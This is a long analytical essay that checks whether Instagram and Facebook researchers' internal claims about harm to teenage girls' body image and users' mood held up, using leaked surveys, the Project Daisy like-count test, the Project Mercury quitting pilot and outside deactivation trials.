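# How well insiders at technology companies predicted the social harms of their products

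## What counts as an insider prediction, and how to check one

Technology companies employ people to find out how their products affect users. Social media firms run surveys, focus groups and experiments. Game studios and phone makers have designers and safety staff who hear the complaints first, and some companies appoint outside advisers. Some of these people have concluded that a product was harming its users, or soon would, and have said so in slides, memos and meetings, often years before anyone outside could measure the effect. Journalists, lawmakers and plaintiffs' lawyers have treated such statements as proof that the companies knew. Whether the insiders were right is a separate question, and it now matters for AI chatbots too, because their makers have to judge before release how a product will affect the people who confide in it.

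The best-known insider statement is one line on a 2019 slide by researchers at Instagram, the photo-sharing app owned by Facebook (now Meta): "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) made the line public in the Wall Street Journal.

It is hard to say what would make that sentence right. The slide summarized research on girls who already had trouble with body image, but the sentence reads like a claim about a third of all teenage girls. "Worse" could mean anything from a bad ten minutes to an eating disorder. "We make" asserts a cause, but the researchers had asked girls what they thought the cause was. Facebook later added a note to the slides saying that the results rested entirely on participants' perceptions and could not test causal claims. By then the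 company had strong reasons to play the findings down, but the note is correct on this point. "One in three" would be hard to establish even with a perfect experiment, because nobody can observe the same girl over the same year both with and without Instagram.

### Measurements, forecasts and warnings

From here on, an insider prediction means a statement by a company's staff, contractors or appointed advisers that a product or feature causes, or will cause, a given harm. Statements made after leaving count if they report what the person learned inside the company. Warnings from invited guests do not count. For example, Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, visited Facebook's headquarters in January 2020 and told Instagram staff that their efforts against bullying and social pressure probably fell short. His warning is excluded because he was an outside critic, and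 he told Wells and colleagues that nobody there had mentioned internal research showing a problem.

Much of this material is prediction only in a loose sense. It includes measurements, which are findings about harm already happening; forecasts, which are claims about what will happen; and warnings, which are appeals to change course, often with no number attached. Most of the record, including the "one in three" slide, is measurement. The researchers whose files leaked were studying Instagram, which about 22 million American teenagers opened every day, and their job was to find out what was wrong with it. They used methods suited to studying the present. In 2019 and 2020 they ran focus groups, diary studies and online surveys. In 2021 they surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched the answers to company data on how long each person had spent on Instagram and what they had seen there.

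The companies' forecasts were often about things other than social harm, such as publicity. One of the plainest examples in the Instagram papers concerns Project Daisy, a pilot in which Facebook hid the count of "likes" under posts. Employees told chief executive Mark Zuckerberg that they had seen no change in overall well-being, but executives still expected press and parents to take a launch as a sign that Instagram cared about its users.

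Checking a measurement means asking whether later, better studies find the same thing. If Instagram was making some girls feel worse in 2019, and the app has not changed much, an outside team with a better-designed study should be able to detect the effect. A forecast is harder to get right, because its author had no data on the outcome and the world had time to change. Warnings are the hardest to check. Meta researchers wrote in an internal chat that "IG is a drug … we're basically pushers," according to a court filing reported by RNZ (2025). The comparison is neither true nor false, but researchers can test the underlying claim that some users want to stop and can't.

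### How the documents became public

Outsiders know about this work mainly through two former employees and many lawyers. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, took thousands of screenshots of presentations and messages and gave them to the Wall Street Journal and to Congress in 2021. Facebook replied that the Journal had mischaracterized the research. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), released two of the slide decks with notes on every slide and argued that the original audience had understood the limits of the work. In 2023 Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to Instagram as a consultant, told a Senate subcommittee about surveys of teenagers' bad experiences on the app.

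Lawsuits then overtook whistleblowers as a source of internal documents. The Verge Today (2023) reported that 42 states had sued Meta in October 2023. School districts across the country were also suing, and on 21 November 2025 their lawyers filed a 235-page brief against Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google's YouTube, the *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). It draws on unsealed documents, which are internal company records that a court has made public, often only as quotations in one side's legal argument. Some of the evidence was still sealed when the lawyers filed the brief, and an article that the campaign group Tech Oversight (2025) reposted describes what the public got as "snippets".

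Bloomberg Law's *‘Massive Legal Siege’ Against Social Media Companies Looms* (2025) reports that the litigation has produced millions of pages of internal documents. Outsiders have seen a tiny part, chosen by people who were trying to win. Alarming documents are more likely to be leaked or quoted than reassuring ones, a distortion known as a selection effect. Journalists can correct for it a little. Wells and colleagues, for example, also reported Facebook's finding that the effects of negative social comparison (feeling worse about oneself after seeing other people's posts) were manageable for most teenagers. Lawyers writing a brief have no duty to include such findings. The amount of space a company gets in a brief is also weak evidence about its product. The chapter on what Meta knew about harms runs to about twelve pages and YouTube's to about three, but that may only be because Meta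 did more research or wrote more of it down.

Selection can also hide alarming findings. The districts allege that Meta shut down an experiment on the effects of quitting Facebook once early results looked bad, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). If companies stop studies with bad early results, or staff learn not to start them, then both alarming and reassuring findings are missing, and outsiders can't tell which gap is larger.

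*Mountains of Evidence*, published on After Babel by Haidt and colleagues at New York University, is the fullest catalogue of internal company research that has become public. It lists 31 studies that Meta carried out between 2018 and 2024. Haidt and his colleagues pieced the list together from leaks and from descriptions scattered across legal briefs, and they say they have no other source. They sort the studies into seven groups, three of which consist of what they call testimony, and they acknowledge that witnesses in general "could be mistaken or lying". They treat whether social media is safe for children today as a separate question from whether it caused the rise in adolescent depression during the 2010s. On the second question, they write that the scale of harm suggests an answer but does not prove it.

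The compilers, who favor a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, are less cautious about the 31 studies as a whole. They report that Meta's findings closely match those of academic researchers, and take this as grounds for more confidence. The match would be stronger evidence if someone neutral had selected the 31 from all the studies Meta ran. Even basic facts can become unclear when a study is reported through a brief. After Babel dates the quitting experiment to 2019, while Insurance Journal dates it to 2020.

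The record therefore can't show how often insiders were right, because predictions of harms that never came, and correct predictions that a product would be fine, don't surface in lawsuits or leaks. The software engineer Dan Luu avoided this problem when he checked old predictions about the future by taking his forecasters from a list someone else had compiled, Wikipedia's page of well-known futurists. Leaked documents don't allow that, but they do let us check individual statements, because how a claim about Instagram reached the newspapers doesn't affect whether it is true. Comparisons between kinds of prediction hold up if leakers and lawyers favored alarming documents about equally across all the kinds, which seems plausible but is hard to show.

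### Four questions and four verdicts

Checking a single statement means asking whether the harm occurred, whether it was as large as the insider predicted, whether it affected the people they named, and whether it came about through the mechanism they described.

An insider can easily be right that a product causes harm but wrong about how large the harm is, who suffers it, and what causes it. If later research shows that Instagram does make some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies, the size of the effect will still be open. The slide was weak evidence of size because fewer than 150 girls across six countries had answered the questions on body image, according to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*. It will also be open whether girls suffer more than boys, or whether the harm is limited to girls who were already unhappy. A company needs to know the mechanism to choose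 a remedy. If girls feel worse because they compare themselves with friends, removing diet advertisements won't help them much. Teenagers had told Facebook in focus groups that "like" counts made them anxious, but when Project Daisy hid the counts, their well-being did not measurably improve.

The answers lead to one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Borne out | Good evidence answers yes to every question that the statement addressed |
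| Partly borne out | The harm occurred, but the size, the people or the mechanism was wrong or remains unknown |
| Not borne out | Studies able to detect the predicted harm looked for it and did not find it |
| Not testable | The wording is too vague, or nobody has the data that a test would need |

The last two are easy to confuse. A shortage of outside studies is not evidence that an insider's prediction was wrong, particularly when the company holds the data.

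### What kind of study can settle it

Suppose 1,000 teenagers rate their mood from 0 to 100, and the average is 60. The standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of scores, is 20, so roughly two-thirds of them score between 40 and 80.

Now suppose that the third of teenagers who use an app most have an average mood score of 56, and the others average 62. Mood and use are correlated, but the correlation alone doesn't show why. The app may be lowering heavy users' mood, unhappy teenagers may be turning to the app, or trouble at home may be causing both the unhappiness and the scrolling. Zuckerberg made this point to the Senate in 2024, and the logic is sound.

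A randomized trial avoids this problem. Researchers pick 500 of the teenagers at random to give up the app for a month. Apart from chance differences, the two halves start out alike in mood, family and everything else, so a clear gap at the end comes from quitting. Researchers call this design a deactivation experiment. If the quitters average 64.4 at the end and the others average 60, quitting raised mood by 4.4 points, or 0.22 SD (4.4 divided by the standard deviation of 20). Burnell and colleagues (2025) found the same average benefit across trials in which people cut back on social media, and After Babel relies on that figure. The benefit is modest for any one person. About 59 in 100 quitters would score above the other group's average, compared with 50 in 100 if quitting had no effect. It could still matter a good deal across tens of millions of users.

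The trial cannot show how the 4.4-point gain was distributed among the people who quit. Perhaps each of them gained 4.4 points, or perhaps one in five gained 22 and the rest gained nothing. Joseph Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist, has made a related complaint about Meta's published research. As The Conversation summarizes it, a study of the average user can be accurate and still mislead, because among billions of users a great many can be seriously harmed even when the average effect is harmless. So a small average effect neither confirms nor refutes a claim like "one in three". To test such a claim more closely, a trial would have to recruit girls who already felt bad about their bodies and report their results separately. It would still miss effects that depend on everyone being on the app at once, since a girl who quits alone still goes to school with people who haven't.

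### Heeded warnings and court judgments

Some correct predictions will look false afterwards because the company acted on them. If a safety team warns that a new messaging feature will let adults contact children, and the company switches it off for minors before launch, few children will receive such messages, and two years later the warning will look unfounded. The forecasting consultancy TFI says that "the best forecasts are often never borne out" because of the decisions people make in response. It concludes that one should judge a forecast by whether it improved the decision. This is reasonable advice for a manager, but it gives a historian no way to tell a heeded warning from a false alarm.

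A comparison group can show whether a warning the company acted on was correct. Companies routinely run A/B tests, which randomly assign live users to one of two versions of a product and compare the results. A firm that kept some adult users on the old version would know what harm the change had prevented. Without such a comparison, the warning belongs under "not testable". This rule probably gives insiders too little credit, since the warnings that persuaded management are the least likely to be followed by visible harm.

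Courts examine the same documents as researchers but answer a different question, so their decisions can't settle whether a prediction was right. In February 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) refused to throw out the claims of the Breathitt County school district in Kentucky. That ruling means only that a jury could reasonably side with the district. The district's lawyers had argued for a lower standard of proof than a scientist would accept. Their brief contends that the districts need not quantify how much particular students used each platform or rule out every other possible cause. Both positions may be legally sound, but measuring use and accounting for other causes make up most of a researcher's task.

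A jury in a civil case decides whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, for one plaintiff, under one state's law. A settlement establishes even less, because a company facing many similar claims may pay to limit its exposure whatever it thinks of the evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 other school districts had brought similar claims. Trials are useful for studying predictions mainly because they make documents and testimony public.

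### A precedent: forecasts of the telephone

*Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), by Ithiel de Sola Pool, was an earlier attempt at this kind of scoring. Pool, who directed a research program on communications policy at MIT, compared what people had expected of the telephone between its invention in 1876 and the Second World War with what happened. According to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*, Pool and a group of students read official documents, trade publications, speeches by government and business leaders, and marketing literature. They found 186 predictions spanning 65 years. Pool sorted these into four groups: predictions that people would use the telephone in a certain way, predictions that this use would change society in a certain way, predictions that the telephone would change society but that didn't specify a use, and all others.

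According to Book and Frontani's summary of Pool's results in *Forecasting the Internet* (2002), the best forecasts came from people who considered both what the technology could do and what somebody would pay for. Few people did both, and those who did tended to be building the system. In 1878, Alexander Graham Bell wrote to investors describing wires that would run to houses and shops and meet at a central office, much as gas and water pipes did, and the industry went on to build something close to this. Journalists and reformers, not the developers or the police, forecast that the telephone would defeat crime.

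That is encouraging for insiders, with some reservations. Working in the industry was not enough to predict well. Elisha Gray, who came within hours of beating Bell to the patent office, had written in 1875 that the talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present", according to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*. Bell also predicted a use and a market, while Instagram's researchers described an effect on people's feelings, and people who are good at the first kind of prediction may not be good at the second. Pool's sources leaned towards optimism, unlike leaked documents, because people selling telephones had reason to promise good things in public. Pool also wrote that "Post-diction is almost as hard as prediction", having found the predictions hard to score even with a century of hindsight.

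Book and Frontani applied Pool's method to 244 predictions about the internet from 1993 to 1995, but they graded none of them because most were too vague to measure. One exception was a guess by Nicholas Negroponte of MIT that a billion people would be connected by 2000. Negroponte gave a number and a date, so anyone can check his guess, which was far too high.

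## Instagram and how teenage girls felt about their bodies

Instagram's researchers came to study body image through their work on social comparison. In 1954 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people have an inborn drive to judge themselves, and that they compare themselves with other people when they lack an objective measure. An upward comparison, with someone who seems better looking or more successful, can inspire a person or make her feel worse. People make many upward comparisons on a photo app where users post their best pictures, touch up their faces and count each other's likes.

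Facebook had studied social comparison before the famous slide and published some of what it found. In *Social Comparison and Facebook*, Burke, Cheng and de Gant (2020) surveyed 38,000 people in 18 countries and matched their answers to a month of logged activity on the site. People who compared themselves with others more often also spent more time on Facebook and saw more feedback on their friends' posts. One in five recalled a recent post that had made them feel worse about themselves. An internal document from June 2019, obtained by The Wire, also covers 18 countries. Its stated purpose was to guide product development "to reduce harmful outcomes". In the leaked Instagram studies, researchers went further and asked users about their bodies and whether the app was to blame.

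### Whom "one in three" refers to

The slide came from a survey called "Hard Life Moments", which researchers shared inside the company in November 2019. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center and Public Interest Tech Lab, describes the designs of this survey and the 18 other studies in Frances Haugen's disclosures. The survey reached 22,410 users aged 13 and over in the United States, Japan, Brazil, Indonesia, Turkey and India.

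According to Facebook's notes on the slides, each person answered six yes-or-no questions, drawn at random from a list of 22 troubles, about whether they had experienced that trouble anywhere in the past 30 days. Anyone who said yes at least once got a follow-up about one of the troubles they had reported, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact. The "one in three" figure therefore covers only girls who had just reported a problem with body image. According to Raychoudhury, 22% of these girls said Instagram made the problem better and 45.5% said it made no difference, leaving 32.5% who said it made things worse.

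The figure would be smaller as a share of all teenage girls on Instagram. More than half of all the survey's respondents reported body image trouble, according to *Research on Instagram and teens*, the campaign group Fairplay's summary of six leaked studies. If about half of teenage girls did too, roughly one girl in six said that Instagram had made an existing problem worse that month. Raychoudhury complained that the Wall Street Journal had not made explicit that the figure covered only girls with body image issues. The slide's own headline left out this restriction, but Wells and colleagues had added, directly after the quotation, that the slide summarized research about girls "who experience the issues".

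The follow-up question on body image also had fewer than 150 respondents, so the "one in three" were fewer than 50 girls. The respondents were not a random sample, but even if they had been, the margin of error would put the true share anywhere from about 25% to 40%. The gap between "worse" and "better" was 10.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the survey could not establish that more girls felt harmed than helped. Facebook nevertheless conceded in its public reply that body image was the one issue of twelve on which girls reported more harm than help.

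A second well-known figure appeared in March 2020, when researchers told colleagues that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. The study they were presenting consisted of three focus groups with 15 young women in all, a five-day online diary kept by ten more people, and interviews with seven of the diarists. A sample of 25 people is too small to produce a population percentage. The 32% is almost certainly the 2019 result again, and news reports that gave both numbers were probably counting one finding twice.

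### The larger surveys of 2020 and 2021

The company's better evidence got less attention. In April 2020 its researchers reported on 36,000 teenagers in the United States, Britain and India. They did not limit their questions to girls who already had a body image problem. Among girls, 37% said other people's Instagram posts often or very often made them less happy with their looks or bodies, and 26% said they often felt worse about themselves in general.

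In December 2020 the company surveyed 50,590 people of all ages in ten countries, and reported the results internally in February 2021. Again, 37% of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance. 48% said they often or always compared their looks with those of people on Instagram, and 34% reported feeling a lot of or extreme pressure to look perfect there.

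| Survey | Who answered | What teenage girls reported |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Fewer than 150 girls who had just reported a body image problem | 32.5% said Instagram made it worse; 22% said better |
| April 2020 | 36,000 teenage users in three countries, both sexes | 37% often felt worse about their bodies because of others' posts |
| December 2020 | 50,590 users of all ages in ten countries | 37% often saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies |

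The 2019 slide is often misread to mean that a third of all teenage girls on Instagram feel worse about their bodies because of the app. That figure is close to what girls told the company in two much larger surveys. The survey questions differed from the slide's, so the results don't validate the slide, but correcting "one in three" to "one in six" doesn't settle how many girls were affected.

These surveys also recorded only what girls believed was affecting them. In the December 2020 survey, 32% of teenage girls felt bad about their appearance independently of the app. Across all ages, 26% of people often saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, and 23% often saw posts that made them feel better. It would be misleading for a company or a critic to report only the 26% figure.

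### How well Facebook's reply holds up

In September 2021 Raychoudhury disputed the Journal's account, arguing among other things that some of the research relied on only 40 teenagers. This is true of the focus groups behind another much-quoted slide, on which researchers had written that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression and that the reaction was "unprompted". It is hard to believe that the reaction was unprompted, because the company had recruited people who were struggling with things like low self-esteem or loneliness, and the moderators' script, according to Facebook's notes, included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse.

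Facebook was also right about a figure on suicidal thoughts. The Journal had reported that, among teenagers with such thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. The survey's analysts had left out everyone who said that none of their troubles began on the app, which roughly doubled the percentages. Of the about 2,600 teenagers surveyed, 16 traced suicidal thoughts to Instagram, or less than 1%. The report that more than 40% of users who felt unattractive said the feeling began on Instagram seems to rely on the same calculation. If so, the share was nearer 20%.

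The argument about small samples doesn't apply to the surveys of 36,000 and 50,590 people, neither of which Raychoudhury mentioned. As evidence of Instagram's benefits, Raychoudhury pointed out that on 11 of the 12 issues, girls who were struggling were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Among girls who had felt sad in the past month, for example, 57% said it made things better and 9% said worse. But the company also insisted that this kind of survey could not measure cause and effect. By that reasoning, the girls' answers can't show that Instagram helped them either, as Facebook acknowledged at one point in its notes. Relief from loneliness would also not cancel out harm to body image, particularly if the two happened to different girls.

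Only the reply's point about method is correct. Facebook's own researchers had collected opinions about causes, and to test those opinions, someone had to change the app or what people saw on it.

### Project Daisy

Facebook changed the app once, in a trial that hid like counts. The team predicted that hiding the counts would take pressure off sharing and reduce negative social comparison, and it had good reasons. Of the teenagers who had started a post and given up, 37% said one reason was that it wouldn't get enough likes or comments. In the April 2020 survey, 27% of girls said they often felt worse about themselves because of other people's like counts.

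The prototype hid a post's like count from everyone except the person who posted it. Starting in mid-November 2019, Instagram gave it to 12% of its monthly users for six weeks to measure its effect on the business. In a separate A/B test, researchers surveyed teenagers and adults about their well-being before the change and again in the third and seventh weeks, and compared those who had the new version with those who had the old one.

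Users whose like counts were hidden cared less about likes and were less likely to compare their own totals with others'. One was pleased that "my post flop thing won't happen anymore", because nobody else would see when a post got few likes. Negative social comparison overall fell by about 2%, a figure that Euronews (2021) also reported from the leaked papers. Overall well-being did not change, as the Journal had revealed.

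Meta's own experiment partly supports the claim that visible like counts make users feel worse, but the benefit of hiding them was far smaller than the teenagers' own accounts would suggest. More than a quarter of girls said like counts often made them feel worse, yet hiding the counts barely reduced social comparison. The two numbers measure different things, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but they do suggest that asking people what causes their distress is a poor way to estimate how much a particular fix will help.

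The test had limits that could have hidden a larger benefit. It lasted less than two months, and girls could still see their own totals, which were part of what had worried them. Their friends could probably see those totals too, because in an ordinary A/B test most of a user's friends are outside the trial. The test also left the photographs in place, and someone who feels bad after looking at a model's body has little reason to feel better because the number under the picture is gone. The lack of change in well-being is therefore not evidence that Instagram as a whole was harmless.

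The change also reduced Instagram's revenue by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 points, and people clicked on fewer ads. The researchers tentatively recommended a launch on Instagram but called it "a judgment call". They advised against a launch on Facebook, where a test in Australia had helped teenagers but done little for older users. Instagram planned to launch the feature in March 2020 but did so in May 2021, with it off by default. People who choose to hide likes differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups after the launch would be weak evidence of what hiding likes does.

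### Experiments outside the company

In many experiments, psychologists have randomly assigned people to see different pictures to test whether idealized images cause body dissatisfaction. *Social media, body image, and the question of causation* (de Valle et al., 2021) pooled 24 samples, totaling 3,816 participants, from experiments that compared images of ideal looks with material unrelated to appearance. It found that the ideal images harmed body image.

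A later and broader synthesis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison* (2023), combined 48 articles with 7,679 participants. In all the experiments, some participants saw posts about someone who seemed better off than they were. Their body image was 0.31 standard deviations (SD) lower than that of the comparison groups, a larger gap than for self-esteem or mental health (both 0.21 SD). This gap means that about 62 in 100 people in the comparison groups would feel better about their bodies than the average person who had seen the posts.

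This is good evidence that the harm the insiders described is real, at least for a short time. The meta-analysis cites a 2020 trial that found no causal link between social media use and body dissatisfaction, but the pooled result points clearly toward harm, and it doesn't depend on people's opinions about what Instagram did to them. In February 2026 Mark Zuckerberg told a Los Angeles jury, in a case about whether Meta's platforms addict and harm children, that the existing science had not proved that social media causes mental health harms, according to the Associated Press (2026). That may or may not be true of depression or anxiety over months and years, but it poorly describes the research on how people feel about their bodies after looking at idealized pictures.

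The experiments are much weaker evidence of how large the effect is. Participants in a laboratory may see only enviable bodies, whereas a real feed mixes them with jokes and photos of pets. Some comparison groups looked at people worse off than themselves, which may have made them feel better and widened the difference between the groups. A girl who opens Instagram every day also sees far more pictures of enviable bodies than any experimenter would show her, and the effect could build up or wear off with repetition. An average also doesn't show whether a third of girls are affected badly or all of them slightly.

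Research supports the insiders' focus on girls, but the evidence about teenagers is limited. Negative comparison was more common among women and girls than among men and boys in almost every country that Facebook's researchers examined. Euronews notes one exception among nine countries, Indian men. Outside studies have mostly found that women compare themselves with others more than men do, and in one trial a week off Instagram raised life satisfaction only for women. Teenage girls report the most trouble, but others are also at risk, since idealized images lower men's body satisfaction too.

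Most participants in the experiments are women in their early twenties. Researchers have reason to expect adolescents to react differently, but they disagree about how. An older study found that comparison hurt adolescents more than young adults. However, in a survey of 1,000 Dutch 14- and 15-year-olds, respondents reported more positive than negative emotions when they compared themselves with others on social media. The experimental result probably applies to 14-year-old girls too, though this requires a small extrapolation.

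The evidence partly supports the claim that Instagram makes body image worse for one in three teenage girls. The claim is right about the direction of the effect, and girls are a reasonable group to worry about. But nobody has confirmed the proportion, and the people who wrote the slide had no good way of knowing it.

### Which posts do the damage

As their data improved, the insiders changed their minds about whose posts most affected how girls compared themselves with others. In the small March 2020 study, they concluded that celebrities' posts were more frequent but friends' posts had more effect. A year later, using a December 2020 survey of 50,590 people, colleagues reached nearly the opposite view. They found that appearance comparison was associated with posts from the most-followed accounts, and that friends' posts on the same subjects did not trigger it in the same way. Teenage girls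 saw about five posts from the most-followed accounts for every post from a friend.

The 2021 researchers also named the subjects most closely linked to girls feeling worse: fashion and beauty, relationships, Western pop stars who show off their bodies, and other pictures that draw attention to women's bodies. These subjects made up a quarter of what people saw on Instagram and a third of what teenage girls saw. The researchers recommended showing less such celebrity content and more from close friends. If the 2020 study had been right, this would have been the wrong remedy.

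Even the later finding is a correlation, and another survey, of about 100,000 people in March and April 2020, complicates it. People who saw more celebrities in the main feed reported more negative comparison, but those who saw more celebrities in Stories, the short posts that vanish after a day, reported less. The researchers guessed that this was because Stories are less polished, and noted that they also carry no like counts. If they were right, negative comparison depends more on how perfect a picture looks than on who posted it. This would fit an outside experiment in which young women who briefly viewed body-positive posts felt more satisfied with their bodies, although they also became more preoccupied with appearance.

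Beauty filters came under suspicion for the same reason. In 2019 several senior executives, including Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, backed a proposal to disable them, but Zuckerberg rejected it. He testified in 2026 that Meta had paused filters that mimic plastic surgery after hearing outside concerns about young girls, then let users create them again but did not recommend them, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*. The internal surveys linked viewing selfies to negative comparison but could not separate the effect of filters from the effect of the faces themselves, so they cannot show whether the warning about filters was right.

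Later, in its most detailed internal study of what unhappy teenagers see, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers over the 2023–24 school year how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Staff then reviewed samples of what each had seen over three months. *Instagram Shows More 'Eating Disorder Adjacent' Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, gives the results. "Eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what was seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, and 3.3% of what the others saw. These posts prominently displayed certain body parts, judged body types or concerned disordered eating. Meta's existing filters, built to catch posts that break its rules, missed 98.5% of the wider set of sensitive posts that the researchers thought might be unsuitable for teenagers.

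The researchers wrote that they could not tell whether the material made teenagers feel bad or teenagers who already felt bad were seeking it out. Jenny Radesky, a pediatrics professor at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, replied in effect that most of what people see comes from the feed rather than from searches. That answers only part of the objection, because recommendation software uses what a person lingers on to choose what to show next. The most likely explanation is a loop in which a girl who is unhappy with her body looks longer at other bodies, Instagram shows her more of them, and she feels worse.

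Outsiders have tested parts of this loop, and their findings partly support the insiders' account. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* found that Instagram recommended accounts full of pictures of underweight women to users who had shown an interest in getting thin, and that many of those accounts openly promoted anorexia or bulimia. The randomized experiments support the last step of the loop, that comparison with idealized bodies lowers body satisfaction. But nobody has measured how much the recommendations add to the harm, so it remains uncertain how much of the threefold difference comes from the software and how much from the teenagers' own choices.

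The most serious claim in the March 2020 study was that Instagram's features could send teenagers "spiraling toward eating disorders" and depression, as Wells and colleagues put it. Angela Guarda, who directs the eating disorders program at Johns Hopkins Hospital, estimated that social media apps played a role in the illness of about half the program's patients. But her estimate covers only people who became ill, and the experiments measure passing feelings, not disorders that take months to develop. The prediction can't be tested for now, because a proper test would follow a large group of girls for several years and compare their health with what Instagram had shown them, and Meta holds the data on what they were shown.

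## Facebook's experiment on quitting, and users' mood

Instagram's researchers mostly asked users how the app affected them. In 2019 Meta also began Project Mercury, a deactivation experiment with the survey firm Nielsen. According to LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025), the company wanted to learn how its apps affected "polarization, news consumption, well-being, and daily social interactions".

The researchers planned to have people give up the apps for a month, and ran a one-week pilot first. People who stopped using Facebook for that week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project and did not publish the results. The school districts' brief of November 2025 made them public. On After Babel, Haidt and his colleagues call the pilot the most incriminating of the 31 internal studies in their catalogue.

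### The dispute over the pilot

Both sides accept that the people who quit reported feeling better and that Meta then stopped the research. They disagree about why people felt better. Participants in a drug trial can take a placebo without knowing it, but people who quit Facebook know they have quit. Someone who has read for years that Facebook is bad for people may expect to feel better without it, and may then feel better or report feeling better as a result. Psychologists call this an expectation effect. Meta internally blamed the "existing media narrative" for tainting the findings, according to Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025).

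Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, gave a similar explanation after the lawyers filed the brief. He said the pilot was meant to test whether the design could overcome expectation effects, and that Meta did not go on to the full study because the design failed to do so. Morris, in *Allegations against Meta*, quotes him as saying the result "doesn't show anything about the actual effect of using the platform".

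If participants' expectations could explain the improvement, the pilot cannot show how much of it came from being off Facebook, but that doesn't mean none of it did. Researchers can look for expectation effects, for instance by asking participants beforehand what they expect and checking whether those who expected no change also improved. The public quotations don't show whether Meta did this.

At least one researcher at Meta rejected the official view, writing that "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison", followed by an unhappy face. It is unclear how many colleagues agreed. Reuters initially reported that staff had assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. The version Insurance Journal carried a day later mentions only one staffer and leaves Clegg out. The researcher's message is also narrower than the lawyers'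 claim, because it concerns social comparison, not depression or anxiety. People who stop looking at their friends' posts have fewer chances to compare themselves with those friends, whether or not they become happier.

Another employee worried, in Reuters' paraphrase, that keeping quiet would be like cigarette makers hiding what they knew. The fuller quotation in LegalReader is a question about publicity that begins, "If the results are bad and we don't publish and they leak". The wording suggests that the employee did not yet know the results, so the remark is poor evidence that staff thought Facebook was harmful. The employee did, however, correctly predict how a leak would look.

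The lawyers also accuse Meta of lying to Congress by saying that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The public quotations from the pilot show that Meta had a method that could have produced a better answer, but they don't prove that its answer was false, because none of them concern teenage girls in particular.

The documents behind these quotations were not public when the lawyers filed the brief, and Meta asked the court to strike them. Stone said the company objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal. The sample size remains sealed, and the public quotations give no ages, effect sizes or margins of error. The sample size matters because a simple two-group trial would need nearly 9,000 people to have a good chance of detecting the effect that outside researchers later found for Facebook. A pilot with a few hundred people would usually miss an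 effect that small, and if it did find one, would probably overestimate it.

Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that in August 2026 a Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury the company should not publish its user research, because people would misinterpret and misrepresent it. The confusion over Instagram's "one in three" slide somewhat supports this argument. But keeping Project Mercury private did not prevent misreadings, because outsiders had to judge the experiment from a few sentences that the company's opponents had picked.

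### The trial before the 2020 election

Outside research preceded Project Mercury. In January 2019, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had already reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* that people who left Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections had higher well-being. Stone acknowledged this by calling Meta's pilot a confirmation of public research.

Meta also kept studying the subject, and in early 2020 it began working with outside academics on a far larger trial. The academics took no pay and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. Meta would probably not have agreed to those terms if it had been determined to prevent all evidence of this kind. However, the trial was designed mainly to study politics, with users' mood as a secondary outcome, and it included no one under 18.

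*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized trials, one with 19,857 Facebook users and the other with 15,585 Instagram users. The participants were American adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app and were willing to leave it for $25 a week. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election. They offered the rest, the control group, $25 to stay off it for only the first week.

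The researchers had the control group quit for a week too, to reduce the problem that Meta blamed for the failure of Project Mercury. Everybody therefore agreed to quit, lost access to an account for a while and knew that the study was about quitting. The final survey, which began on 4 November, asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious during the past four weeks. The control group had been back online since 30 September, so their week off fell outside that period. In effect, the trials compared five more weeks away with five weeks of ordinary use.

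The design can't completely remove expectation effects, because people who had been away for six weeks knew they had been away. On a typical day, 15 to 20% of the quitting group used the app anyway. The researchers adjusted for this to estimate the effect of staying away altogether.

On an index combining the three answers, people who quit Facebook scored 0.060 SD better than the control group, and people who quit Instagram scored 0.041 SD better. Quitting Facebook would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms, the change is equivalent to about 4 in 100 people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

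| People and treatment | Average improvement | Where the middle person ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting Instagram, 2020 | 0.041 SD | 51.6th percentile |
| Quitting Facebook, 2020 | 0.060 SD | 52.4th percentile |
| Quitting in seven earlier trials, weighted average | 0.11 SD | 54.4th percentile |
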